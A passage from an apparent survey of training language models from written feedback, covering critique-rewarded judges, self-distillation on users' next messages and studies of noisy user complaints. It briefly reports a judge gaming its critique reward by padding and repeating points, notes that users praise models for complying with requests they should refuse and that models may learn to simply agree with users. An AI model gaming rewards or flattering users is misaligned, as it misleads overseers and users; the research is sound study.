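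Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explained their choices, to measure how often a judge chooses correctly but gives an unsound critique. When the judge chose correctly, its critique was unsound 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a seven-billion-parameter reward model. These rates may be too high, because the researchers counted a critique as unsound if it didn't match the human one closely enough, and a judge could have a good reason that the annotator didn't mention.

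Their remedy is to reward the judge for agreeing with the human critique as well as the human choice. GPT-5 mini extracts the main points from both critiques and counts how many match. If the person made $h$ points, the judge made $g$ and $m$ of them match, the similarity is

$$F_1=\frac{2m}{h+g}$$

Suppose the person made three points, the judge made four, and two match. The similarity is 4/7, or 0.57. The judge gets a reward of 1 for choosing correctly and a bonus if the similarity is above 0.5. A fifth point that didn't match would reduce the similarity to exactly 0.5, and the judge would lose the bonus. A judge that chooses the wrong answer gets no reward, however good its critique is.

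GPT-5 mini needs a human critique as a reference to judge other critiques reliably. On 49 critiques that the researchers had checked by hand, it identified the sound ones with 86% accuracy when it compared their main points with those of a human critique, and with 49% accuracy when it had no human critique to compare them with.

Only 36,000 of the 164,000 training examples had human critiques. For the rest, a second model predicted the bonus from the question, the two answers and the judge's critique. The researchers kept retraining this model on the examples with human critiques, because its predictions became less accurate as the judge changed.

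The resulting seven-billion-parameter judge chose correctly 63.4% of the time on average across seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for a judge trained only on choices. The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but that doesn't match its seven scores. Both judges wrote critiques before choosing, so this comparison avoids the weakness in Ye and Benton's test, and it shows a small advantage for training on critiques.

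The judges differed more when the researchers used them to train a policy. Four language models compared the resulting answers. They preferred those from the policy trained with the critique-based judge 52% of the time and those from the other policy 39% of the time, and called the rest ties. The critique-based judge also wrote more useful critiques. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised programs using only a judge's critiques, 87% of the programs passed their tests with critiques from the critique-based judge, compared with 82% with critiques from the judge trained on choices.

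Rewarding critiques creates new ways to over-optimize. In an early version, the bonus depended only on how many of the person's points the judge covered, and the judge learned to write too many points. The formula above penalizes padding, but after long training the judge began to repeat the same point. Wang and colleagues then instructed GPT-5 mini to check for repetition first.

### Whether the gain holds up

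Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They broke the human critiques in HelpSteer3 into separate reasons and multiplied the reward for a correct choice by a measure of how well the judge model's reasons matched the human ones. Before training, the judge gave about 25% of the human reasons. Training on choices alone reduced this to 21%, while training on both choices and reasons raised it to 37%.

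Training on choices alone also raised the share of the judge's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other, from 18% to 62%. With the human reasons included in training, this share fell to almost zero, and the average score on two benchmarks was four to six points higher than with training on choices alone. However, the judge's reasons improved much less on creative writing that other annotators had assessed, where it gave 25% of the human reasons, compared with 24% before training. Part of what it learned may therefore be what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention.

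The gains in accuracy were harder to reproduce. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the ICML paper's method on two other models and compared it with their own method. The table shows the average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| What the training rewarded | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Correct choices and similarity to human critiques | 66.3% | 67.2% |
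| Correct choices and a checklist learned from human critiques | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Similarity to human critiques made almost no difference in these tests. A rerun of the method from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also showed no gain, but that method could use only the 12,000 examples with human critiques, while the judge trained on choices had all 60,000.

In EnGRICH, a separate model learns from human critiques to write a checklist of the points that a good critique of each pair of answers should cover. It marks each point as covered, missing or wrong in the judge's critique, and the judge's reward increases with the number of points it covers correctly. If all the judge's attempts at a pair lead to the wrong choice, the judge tries again with the marked checklist, but without being told which answer is better.

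Li and colleagues argue that earlier methods waste the content of a critique by reducing it to a number. Their results only partly support this. On Gemma3-12B, average accuracy fell by about one point without the second attempts, and by about two without the checklist's contribution to the reward, which is also a number. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from scoring critiques more precisely. Some may also come from Qwen3.7-Max, the much larger model that turned the human critiques into the first checklists.

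Another approach trains the policy itself to write critiques. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), language-model agents learned to predict an expert model's critiques of their mistakes. In all eight settings, they outperformed agents trained only on the actions the expert would have taken, by an average of 8.4%.

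## Training on the user's next message

Ye and Benton's judge learned from critiques that an expert wrote on request. Chatbot users give similar feedback without being asked when they say that the code crashed, the answer is too long, or they wanted a table. These messages can improve the chatbot's next answer, but developers rarely use them to improve the model itself.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training the model directly on the user's next message. The method needs no ratings, reward model or rewritten answers. It relies on the model's existing ability to understand a complaint once it appears in the conversation.

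### How self-distillation works

Ordinary distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities of a stronger model, the teacher. In *self-distillation*, the student and the teacher are the same model, and the teacher's only advantage is extra text in its prompt. Here, the extra text is the user's next message.

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Kleine Buening and colleagues use these probabilities as follows:

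1. The model answers a request, and the user replies.
2. The researchers add the reply to the original prompt, with a note that it is a future message from the user and should guide the answer.
3. The model doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the old one again and calculates how probable each token would have been if the reply had been in the prompt from the start.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the reply raised its probability and less likely if the reply lowered it. The student's prompt doesn't contain the reply, so the model learns to answer better without it.

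Let $x$ be the conversation up to the request, $y$ the answer and $o$ the user's next message. The *token-level advantage* of the $i$-th token is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before that token. The advantage is positive if the token became more likely and negative if it became less likely.

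In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, for illustration, that the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.9 before the complaint and 0.05 after it. The comma's advantage is then ln(0.05/0.9), or about −2.9, so training strongly discourages it. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its advantage is about +0.2, and training slightly encourages it. Training may discourage the words "water is wet" only slightly, because once the comma is there, even the teacher assigns a high probability to a sentence following it.

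A pairwise comparison puts a single label on the whole answer. Self-distillation and Text2Grad both identify the passages that a critique is about, but Text2Grad needs a second model to mark them, while self-distillation uses the change in the model's own probabilities.

The method can also take into account the words that the model didn't write. At each position, the student's probabilities for all possible tokens should move towards the teacher's, so training minimises

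$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and the teacher's probabilities stay fixed during each update. When the model wrote the answer itself, training with the advantages gives the same update on average. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the advantages in their experiments because they are simpler.

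The teacher's prompt contains the user's message but not the answer it refers to. The teacher receives that answer only one token at a time, during scoring. A correction such as "YES or NO only" makes sense without the answer. From "half as long", however, the teacher can infer that the user wants a shorter answer but not how long the rejected one was.

### Results on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 conversations between real people and chatbots, with about 50,000 user replies. The conversations came from WildFeedback, a dataset that consists of the roughly 3% of WildChat conversations in which users seem to give feedback. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the chatbot responses, so the four models learned from feedback on other models' answers.

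The table shows results for two of the models. IFEval tests whether answers follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B before | After filtered conversations | After unfiltered conversations | Qwen3-4B before | After filtered conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
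| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

Qwen3-8B improved on every test when trained on filtered conversations. When it was trained on the same number of conversations drawn at random from WildChat, its gains on AlpacaEval and IFEval were about half as large, and its maths and coding score fell slightly. Qwen3-4B gained over eight points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on maths and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret users' replies less reliably.

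To test whether the models improved just by imitating GPT-4's answers, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the answers in the conversations and ignored the users' replies. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so imitation doesn't explain the gains. But this test doesn't establish that the gains came from what each user said about each answer. A stricter control would pair every answer with a reply from another conversation.

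Several of the gains are also small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a gain of 1.1 points is about six prompts. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained models on similar conversations and found that repeated runs of the same method had a standard deviation of about one point on IFEval.

Li and colleagues also tested Kleine Buening and colleagues' method on MemoryBench, where a language model plays the user and the test tasks are new. Qwen3-8B's average score barely changed, from 49.2 to 49.6, and a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model's score fell from 49.8 to 48.7. The method helped both models on tasks with short inputs and short answers but made them worse on tasks with long inputs and long answers.

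Li and colleagues got better results by first splitting each message into separate points. They used self-distillation only for points that any valid answer had to satisfy, which raised the averages to 51.9 and 51.4. Adding a second trained component, which determines when an optional wish applies, raised them to 55.9 and 53.2. The splitting may not explain all of the first gain, because they also used a learning rate ten times as high and penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour.

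### Adapting to one user

Training on pooled conversations teaches a model what users in general complain about. If all the messages come from one person, the same method should teach it what that person wants. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with simulated users. In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B summarised Reddit posts for a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. Qwen3-8B played the user and replied briefly to each summary.

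After 50 interactions, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's over 85% of the time, and after 200, over 95% of the time. Training worked at least as well as giving the original model a full description of the user's preferences. When the researchers reversed those preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style.

A longer experiment used more varied requests and introduced three preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each. The user disliked emojis, filler praise, and long lists with heavy formatting. Qwen3-8B kept following the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones, though the three were compatible.

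There was little to learn about each user in the first experiment, which helps explain why 50 interactions were enough. Each user wanted concise or detailed, casual or professional, and beginner-level or expert-level writing. These preferences have eight possible combinations, so three ideal comparisons would be enough to identify a user's combination. The model had a harder task because it also had to discover that these qualities mattered and change how it wrote. Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't train a second model on the same number of comparisons, so the result doesn't show whether a model learns faster from users' messages or from comparisons.

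The simulated users were also unusually helpful. They were instructed to comment only on the preferences in their profile, and the model that played them also judged the results. In Li and colleagues' analysis, a language model rated the feedback as fully usable in 97% of tasks with simulated users but only 50% with real ones.

Personalising a model in this way stores the user's tastes in its weights, so a company with a thousand users would need a thousand sets of trained weights, although each could be a small add-on to a shared model. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method can't distinguish a well-meant correction from an attempt to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

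### Does this maximise the user's hidden reward?

Unlike RLHF, self-distillation never estimates a reward, but Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that it still maximises the user's hidden reward function under two idealised assumptions.

One is about the user, whose next message depends on how rewarding it is to send:

$$p(o \mid x, y) \propto p(o \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y, o)}$$

Here $p(o \mid x)$ is how common the message is in general, and $r(x,y,o)$ is the reward to the user if message $o$ follows answer $y$. As in Jeon and colleagues' framework, the user chooses approximately rationally, with messages as the options. The reward of the answer itself, $r(x,y)$, is the average of $r(x,y,o)$ over the messages the user might send.

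The other assumption is about the model. With the message in its prompt, it should behave as if it had applied Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(y \mid x, o) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, p(o \mid x, y)$$

Combining the two and averaging over the user's possible messages gives the advantage of a whole answer:

$$\mathbb{E}_o\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, o)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = r(x, y) - \log Z(x, y)$$

Training increases the left-hand side. The first term on the right is the hidden reward, and the second term makes the probabilities of the user's messages add up to one.

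This is weaker support than it seems, because $Z$ depends on the answer. An answer with a higher reward can also have a higher $Z$, which cancels some or all of the difference in reward. If the reward depends only on the answer and not on the message, $\log Z$ equals the reward, so every answer has an advantage of zero.

The Bayesian assumption also doesn't match how the method works. Suppose the model is equally likely to answer "YES" or "YES, water is wet." The complaint "I said YES or NO only" follows the long answer half the time and the short one 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the complaint raises the probability that the model gave the long answer from 50% to 98%. The long answer's advantage is therefore positive, and training would encourage what the user complained about.

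Luo and colleagues' feedback-conditional policy follows Bayes' rule, so a harsh critique in its prompt leads to worse answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this by telling the model to use the user's message as guidance. The model then treats "YES or NO only" as an instruction to follow rather than a clue to what it had already written. Because this departs from Bayes' rule, the evidence that self-distillation serves users has to come from experiments.

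### What the teacher should see

The teacher's probabilities depend on what is in its prompt, so some kinds of feedback should teach better than others. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tested this on maths problems, where it is easy to check the answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B in three ways:

- Reinforcement learning (GRPO) with a *binary reward*, which records only whether the final answer is right.
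- Self-distillation with a *reference solution* in the teacher's prompt. The solution is correct but may take a different route from the student's.
- Self-distillation with a *step-aligned critique*. A larger model, QwQ-32B, reads the student's attempt and the reference solution, copies the student's correct steps, replaces the first wrong one and continues to the right answer.

The student attempted each test problem 12 times.

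| Training | Attempts that were correct | Problems where the most common answer was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% |
| Step-aligned critique | 35.8% | 56.7% |

On the share of correct attempts, the step-aligned critique beat the binary reward by 16.11 percentage points and the reference solution by 5.27. The test had only 30 problems, though, and the 5.27-point lead amounts to 19 attempts out of 360. Kara and Ersoy also chose the best checkpoint for each score on those same problems, which tends to make every method look better than it is.

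The token-level advantages suggest why the critique helped. A reference solution differs from the student's in notation and wording, so a teacher conditioned on it assigns lower probabilities to nearly everything the student wrote, including the correct steps. Training then penalizes the student's style as well as its mistakes. With a step-aligned critique, the advantages were positive on the correct steps and sharply negative at the error.

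This pattern depended on what the critic copied. When the critic approved of a correct solution without repeating it, the advantages on that solution were negative. When it copied a wrong step before correcting it, the advantages on that step were positive. Kara and Ersoy think this happens because language models tend to repeat text from their prompts. Copying the student's solution up to the error and leaving out the wrong step worked best.

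Few users write step-aligned critiques, which contain a complete corrected solution and so are closer to direct edits than to messages such as "the second step is wrong". A user who says "the introduction is fine, but the ending is too long" doesn't copy out the introduction, so the teacher might discourage parts of it. A system could first have a model expand the user's message into a step-aligned critique, but this takes more compute and adds another chance to misread the user.

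More detail in the teacher's prompt isn't always better. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced full maths solutions with short hints. Some hints named a strategy, some described how to look at the problem, and some gave only its category. The hints averaged between 18 and 39 tokens, compared with 657 for a solution. The table shows the average of the best scores on three maths competitions.

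| Teacher's extra text | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Strategy | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Way of looking at the problem | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The best hints beat the full solution by 1.4 points for the 4B model and 1.6 for the 8B model, but not for the 1.7B model, the model Kara and Ersoy used. The best kind of hint varied with the model and the task. Most of these differences come from single training runs. When Tian and colleagues repeated training with the last two kinds of hint and the full solution, using three random seeds, both kinds of hint kept a small average lead on the two larger models.

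Tian and colleagues also measured how much each text changed the teacher's probabilities before training. The full solution changed them most at every model size, but training with it didn't work best for the larger models. Large changes are therefore not a sign of useful feedback, since they may reflect differences in wording.

### When the teacher knows too much

A teacher that has read the solution tends to express less uncertainty. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a reasoning model 100 difficult maths problems. The model used words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check" about 180 times per answer on its own, but only about nine times with the full solution in its prompt.

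A student that learns this confident style without having the solution can become less likely to detect its own mistakes. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers written with the solutions in view, its score on a maths competition fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Training on 800 correct answers written without them lowered the score only to 51.0%. Self-distillation with token-level advantages, which is closer to Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, also reduced performance on that competition by about 40%.

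The harm was much smaller in a model that didn't reason at length to begin with. Qwen3-8B's score on the same competition fell from 25% to 23% with its long reasoning switched off. Kara and Ersoy also had their students answer in this mode, as did Tian and colleagues, which may be why self-distillation helped in their experiments.

Kim and colleagues tested solutions rather than user messages, but a correction can also give the teacher information that the student lacks. For example, if a user asks for help with "Python" and then explains that they meant the snake, the teacher sees the explanation and confidently answers about snakes. A student trained to match that answer may learn to guess confidently when it should ask which meaning the user intended.

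### Learning from a second attempt

Song and colleagues use text feedback in a form of self-distillation. The model attempts a problem, a judge critiques the attempt, and the model tries again. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the good second attempts when given only the original problem.

Unlike Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, this one needs a reward for each attempt. In training, it weights each revision by its reward minus the average reward of the model's first attempts at the same problem. If 30% of first attempts are correct, a correct revision gets a weight of 0.7 and a wrong one gets −0.3. Reinforcement learning would usually subtract the average reward of the revisions instead. But if a good critique made every revision succeed, they would all get a weight of zero, and the model would learn nothing from its best examples.

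The other method trains the model to predict the critique of each attempt, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. This helps most when success is rare, because nearly every failure still comes with a critique. The untrained model solved 5.8% of one set of logic puzzles, or about one success in every 17 attempts.

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, with the much larger Qwen3-235B as the judge. The results are for first attempts without a critique.

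| Task | Untrained | Reward only | Learning from second attempts | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Finding the shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Maths (MATH500) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Stories (score out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains are far larger on puzzles than on maths, where the test problems differed more from the training problems. Having critiques in the conversation wasn't enough to improve the model's first attempts. When Song and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts, the model learned to use a critique, but on its first attempt, without one, it solved 35.2% of the logic puzzles, slightly fewer than with the reward alone.

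They also replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Learning from second attempts worked clearly less well on both the logic puzzles and maths. This is one of the more direct tests of whether a written critique helps more than a simple right-or-wrong verdict. However, the judge was far stronger than the model it was teaching, so some of its critiques may have given away part of the solution. An ordinary user's complaint would usually contain less help.

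### Keeping written hypotheses about the user

A single message may not show whether the user has a lasting preference or wanted something different this once. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model keep a written list of hypotheses about the user. Each is a sentence such as "prefers short explanations", with a confidence score from 1 to 5.

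The HypReflect system divides the conversation history into chunks and writes a separate list of hypotheses for each. It then compares the lists, merges hypotheses that agree, and revises those that later evidence contradicts. Updating a single list would be simpler, but an early error could persist, and a recent remark could overwrite an older preference that was still true.

Both the student and the teacher receive the list, and the teacher also receives the user's next message. The list stays in the prompt after training, so one model can serve many users, each with a different list. The researchers compared this with self-distillation on the raw conversation history, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' method. In one test, simulated users commented on the style of each answer, and the score was how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's.

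| Model | Raw history | With hypotheses | With hypotheses and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B | 87.0% | 86.3% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 84.5% | 88.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.0% | 90.3% | 92.1% |

The gains were modest, and hypotheses alone slightly hurt one model. The advantage over training on the raw history grew in longer interactions, because raw-history training became less effective as the history outgrew the space in the prompt. In another test, on users whose conversations it hadn't trained on, the system did slightly better than raw-history training for two of the three models.

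The hypotheses were useful even without training. When Hwang and colleagues gave the final lists to the original models, accuracy at predicting which flight a user would choose rose from about 41% to between 49% and 55%. A user could also read and correct such a list, as in Wojtowicz and colleagues' film experiment, but couldn't read preferences stored in a model's weights. Hwang and colleagues caution that a model given a list of someone's opinions might just learn to agree with that person.

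In the flight task, users revealed their preferences only by choosing flights. Self-distillation on the raw history of those choices raised accuracy from about 41% to between 62% and 74%, and the hypotheses added at most 1.6 points. So self-distillation can also work when the next message is a choice rather than a correction, provided that the model can infer from that choice what it should have recommended.

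## Whether users' complaints are a reliable signal

Kleine Buening and colleagues use self-distillation to train a model on whatever the user writes after its answer. The user may correct the answer, but may also thank the model, ask a new question or express a preference that few other users share. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from such messages.

### What users write after an answer

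Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, went through 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats in which people try out language models. They found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the conversations and sorted them into five types.

| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
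| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and gives information about the fix | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Points out an error and nothing more | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praises the answer | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Only the third type is clearly a correction, though a rephrased request often implies one.

Finding these messages automatically is hard. Mixtral, an open-weight model, flagged 134 passages in the same conversations, and only 58 matched the human labels. Don-Yehiya and colleagues still ran it on the whole collection and got about 174,000 examples. They then fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on about 8,400 answers that users had apparently praised. GPT-4 chose the fine-tuned model's answers over the original model's 78% of the time. Fine-tuning on the same number of randomly chosen answers gave 75%, so most of the gain came from training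 on chat answers, whether or not users had praised them.

### Evidence that the complaints are noisy

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether the content of a complaint helps a model write a better answer. They took 2,000 exchanges in which the user seemed unhappy, half from LMSYS-Chat-1M and half from WildChat. GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers to each request, one given only the request and the other given the rejected answer and the complaint as well. A reward model scored both answers twice, with and without the complaint in its input.

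| What the reward model saw | Wins for the answer written with the complaint, LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| The request only | 19% | 9% |
| The request and the complaint | 48% | 44% |

Showing the complaint to the reward model made a large difference, but the answer written with the complaint still won slightly less than half the time.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 20,000 answers of each kind. GPT-4 graded the resulting models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on 500 questions sampled from WildBench, which has longer requests from real users.

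| Training conversations and model | MT-Bench, answers from the request alone | MT-Bench, answers using the complaint | WildBench, answers from the request alone | WildBench, answers using the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna-7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral-7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

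Complaints helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users mostly state what they need, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely.

The design has two weaknesses. First, the model that wrote the answer from scratch had never seen the rejected answer. A model that sees a bad draft may stay too close to it, so the comparison mixes the effect of the complaint with the effect of the draft. Second, GPT-4o-mini also detected the complaints. In conversations that the researchers had labelled by hand, only 30% of the messages it marked as negative feedback actually were. Some of the noise therefore probably came from ordinary follow-up questions that it misclassified as complaints.

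The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When Liu and colleagues read them, they found that users tended to praise a model for complying with requests it should have refused. Training a model to repeat praised answers would reinforce this behavior.

### Answers with planted errors

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in September 2026 with *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that complaints are useful and that the usual way of evaluating revisions hides it. To be sure of what was wrong with an answer, they took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions, many of them about programming or maths, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors of four kinds:

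- It swapped a cause and its effect, so that raising interest rates caused high inflation instead of responding to it.
- It left out a crucial detail, such as the condition that stops a database command from deleting every user.
- It replaced one name with another, such as the programming library pandas with numpy.
- It reversed the logic, so that an installation went ahead only if the user was *not* an administrator.

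For each error, Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short, casual complaint that explained how to fix it. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then revised the faulty answers with and without the complaint. Both revisions started from the same faulty answer, which makes this a cleaner test than the one by Liu and colleagues. The researchers did the same with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had dealt with the problem.

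| Share of problems fixed | Large model, no complaint | Large model, with complaint | Small model, no complaint | Small model, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints | 70% | 89% | 26% | 53% |

(For planted errors, the paper's tables give the small model 49.2% and 80.8% instead. The gain is over 30 points either way.)

The amount of detail in the complaint also mattered. In a smaller run, the small model fixed 59.5% of planted errors when the user said only that the answer was wrong, and 65.9% when the user said what the problem was. The corresponding figures in the tables are 49.2% with no complaint and 80.8% with a full correction, so a full correction improved the rate about three times as much as a bare "wrong" did. For the large model, a bare "wrong" lowered the success rate on answers with a swapped cause and effect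 from 84.8% to 79.6%, perhaps because the model searched for an error and changed something that was right.

### A judge that hasn't seen the complaint

The main finding comes from pairwise comparisons in which Gemini 3.1 Pro judged which of two revisions was better, one made with the user's complaint and one without. The judge saw both revisions and the conversation up to the user's request, but not the complaint. The table shows how often it preferred the revision made with the complaint, counting only cases where that revision had fixed the problem and the other had not.

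| | Large model's revisions | Small model's revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 54.6% of 205 cases | 80.9% of 574 cases |
| Real complaints | 34.0% of 215 cases | 54.0% of 274 cases |

With real complaints and the large model, the judge actively preferred the unfixed revision 63% of the time and called the rest ties.

The judge could recognise planted errors in an easier comparison, where it chose o3's original answer over the corrupted copy at least 96% of the time. But those two answers differed only in the error, whereas two revisions differ in many ways. Without a complaint to work from, the models focused more on tone, length and formatting, and the judge seems to have rewarded that.

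An extra round of revision didn't help. The researchers took the large model's revisions that hadn't fixed the problem and had the model revise them again, once with the complaint and once without it. In the 123 cases where only the version with the complaint solved the problem, the judge preferred that version 34.2% of the time.

A model also judges revisions less accurately when it would have needed help to fix the error itself. Gemini 3 Flash compared the small model's revisions and chose the fixed one in 87.7% of cases where it could have fixed the error unaided, but in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the complaint. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language-model judges, argues more generally that a model's skill at a task may affect its validity as a judge of that task.

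A shopper choosing between two boots knows which boot they have in mind, but a hired annotator or a language model has to guess, so their comparisons can miss what a correction from the shopper would have supplied. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) similarly found that giving judges the missing context for vague requests changed how often one model beat another and could reverse their ranking.

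### How much of the dispute this settles

A revision counts as having "fixed the problem" if it did what the complaint said, which favours revisions made with access to the complaint. This is fair for planted errors, where the complaint is correct by design. But when real users make mistaken complaints, revisions that follow them also count as successes, so part of the rise from 70% to 89% may come from following mistaken complaints.

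The check was also much less reliable on real conversations. The researchers compared its verdicts with a human annotator's, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors and 0.24 for real complaints. If chance would produce agreement half the time, those values correspond to agreement in about 90% and 62% of cases.

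The human annotator may have been guessing too, since neither the annotator nor the model was the user. Outsiders often guess badly. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions writers reported in their own posts with labels from other people and from language models, and agreement (kappa) ranged from 0 to 0.45.

If the check is unreliable, the 34% figure is especially doubtful, because the check also selected the cases behind it. The judge preferred the large model's complaint-based revision for 32.5% of all the real complaints, and for only 34.0% of the cases where that revision supposedly deserved to win. Either the judge fails to detect the fixes or many of them weren't fixes, and only the original users could say which. The small model's figures are more convincing, since its rate rose from 35.0% over all the complaints to 54.0% in the selected cases.

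The judge couldn't see the users' complaints, which explains part of what Liu and colleagues found. Their reward model, too, rated the complaint-based answers far higher once it could see the complaint. But this doesn't explain why those answers still won less than half the time. It also doesn't easily explain the losses on WildBench, where the questions were new and there were no earlier complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their result to carry over to training, but they didn't train any models.

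The results with planted errors show that a model can use a true complaint to repair the answer that prompted it. But this doesn't weaken the case against using raw complaints to change the answers other people get.

### Who a correction applies to

Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and, after getting one, says that it should be vegan. The *scope* of this correction could be just this recipe, if the user has a vegan guest tonight, or every recipe for this user, if they are vegan. It is almost certainly not every pasta recipe for everyone, but a model that trains on the message without considering its scope will drift toward giving everyone vegan pasta recipes.

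Complaints overrepresent dissatisfied users, which makes the drift worse. Suppose that five people in a hundred who ask for a pasta recipe want a vegan one. Those five complain about the parmesan, and most of the others say nothing. A learner trained only on the complaints gets five examples favoring vegan pasta and none favoring parmesan, whereas comparisons from all hundred would show a strong preference for parmesan. The feedback that Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted in 2024 contained about 15 times as many negative examples as positive ones.

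For the 2026 experiment, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash decide whether each real complaint would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. It accepted 47.9% of them. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these decisions, agreed with 86%, disagreed with 7%, and lacked the knowledge to assess the rest. The revisions used only accepted complaints, so the fix rates for real conversations apply to roughly the more objective half of users' complaints. Liu and colleagues applied no such filter, which may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies.

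The filter also makes the judge's failures harder to explain. It should have removed most complaints that no judge could have predicted, such as a stranger wanting vegan pasta, and left faults that anyone would object to. The judge still missed many of these, which is either a serious failing or further evidence that the check was counting fixes that weren't there.

Throwing away half the complaints is safe, but it loses useful feedback. The filter's instructions treat "Make it shorter" as irrelevant, even though it is a clear request. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) discards less. Its instructions are to drop replies that stray from the original question and turn the rest into rules for a better answer.

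### Sorting a message before learning from it

SLIFT, the message-splitting method that Li and colleagues published in August 2026, gives each point in a message its own scope. To do so, the model compares the point with the original request. Let $V(x)$ be the set of fully valid answers to request $x$, and $V(x;c)$ the valid answers that also satisfy point $c$. The point then falls into one of three classes:

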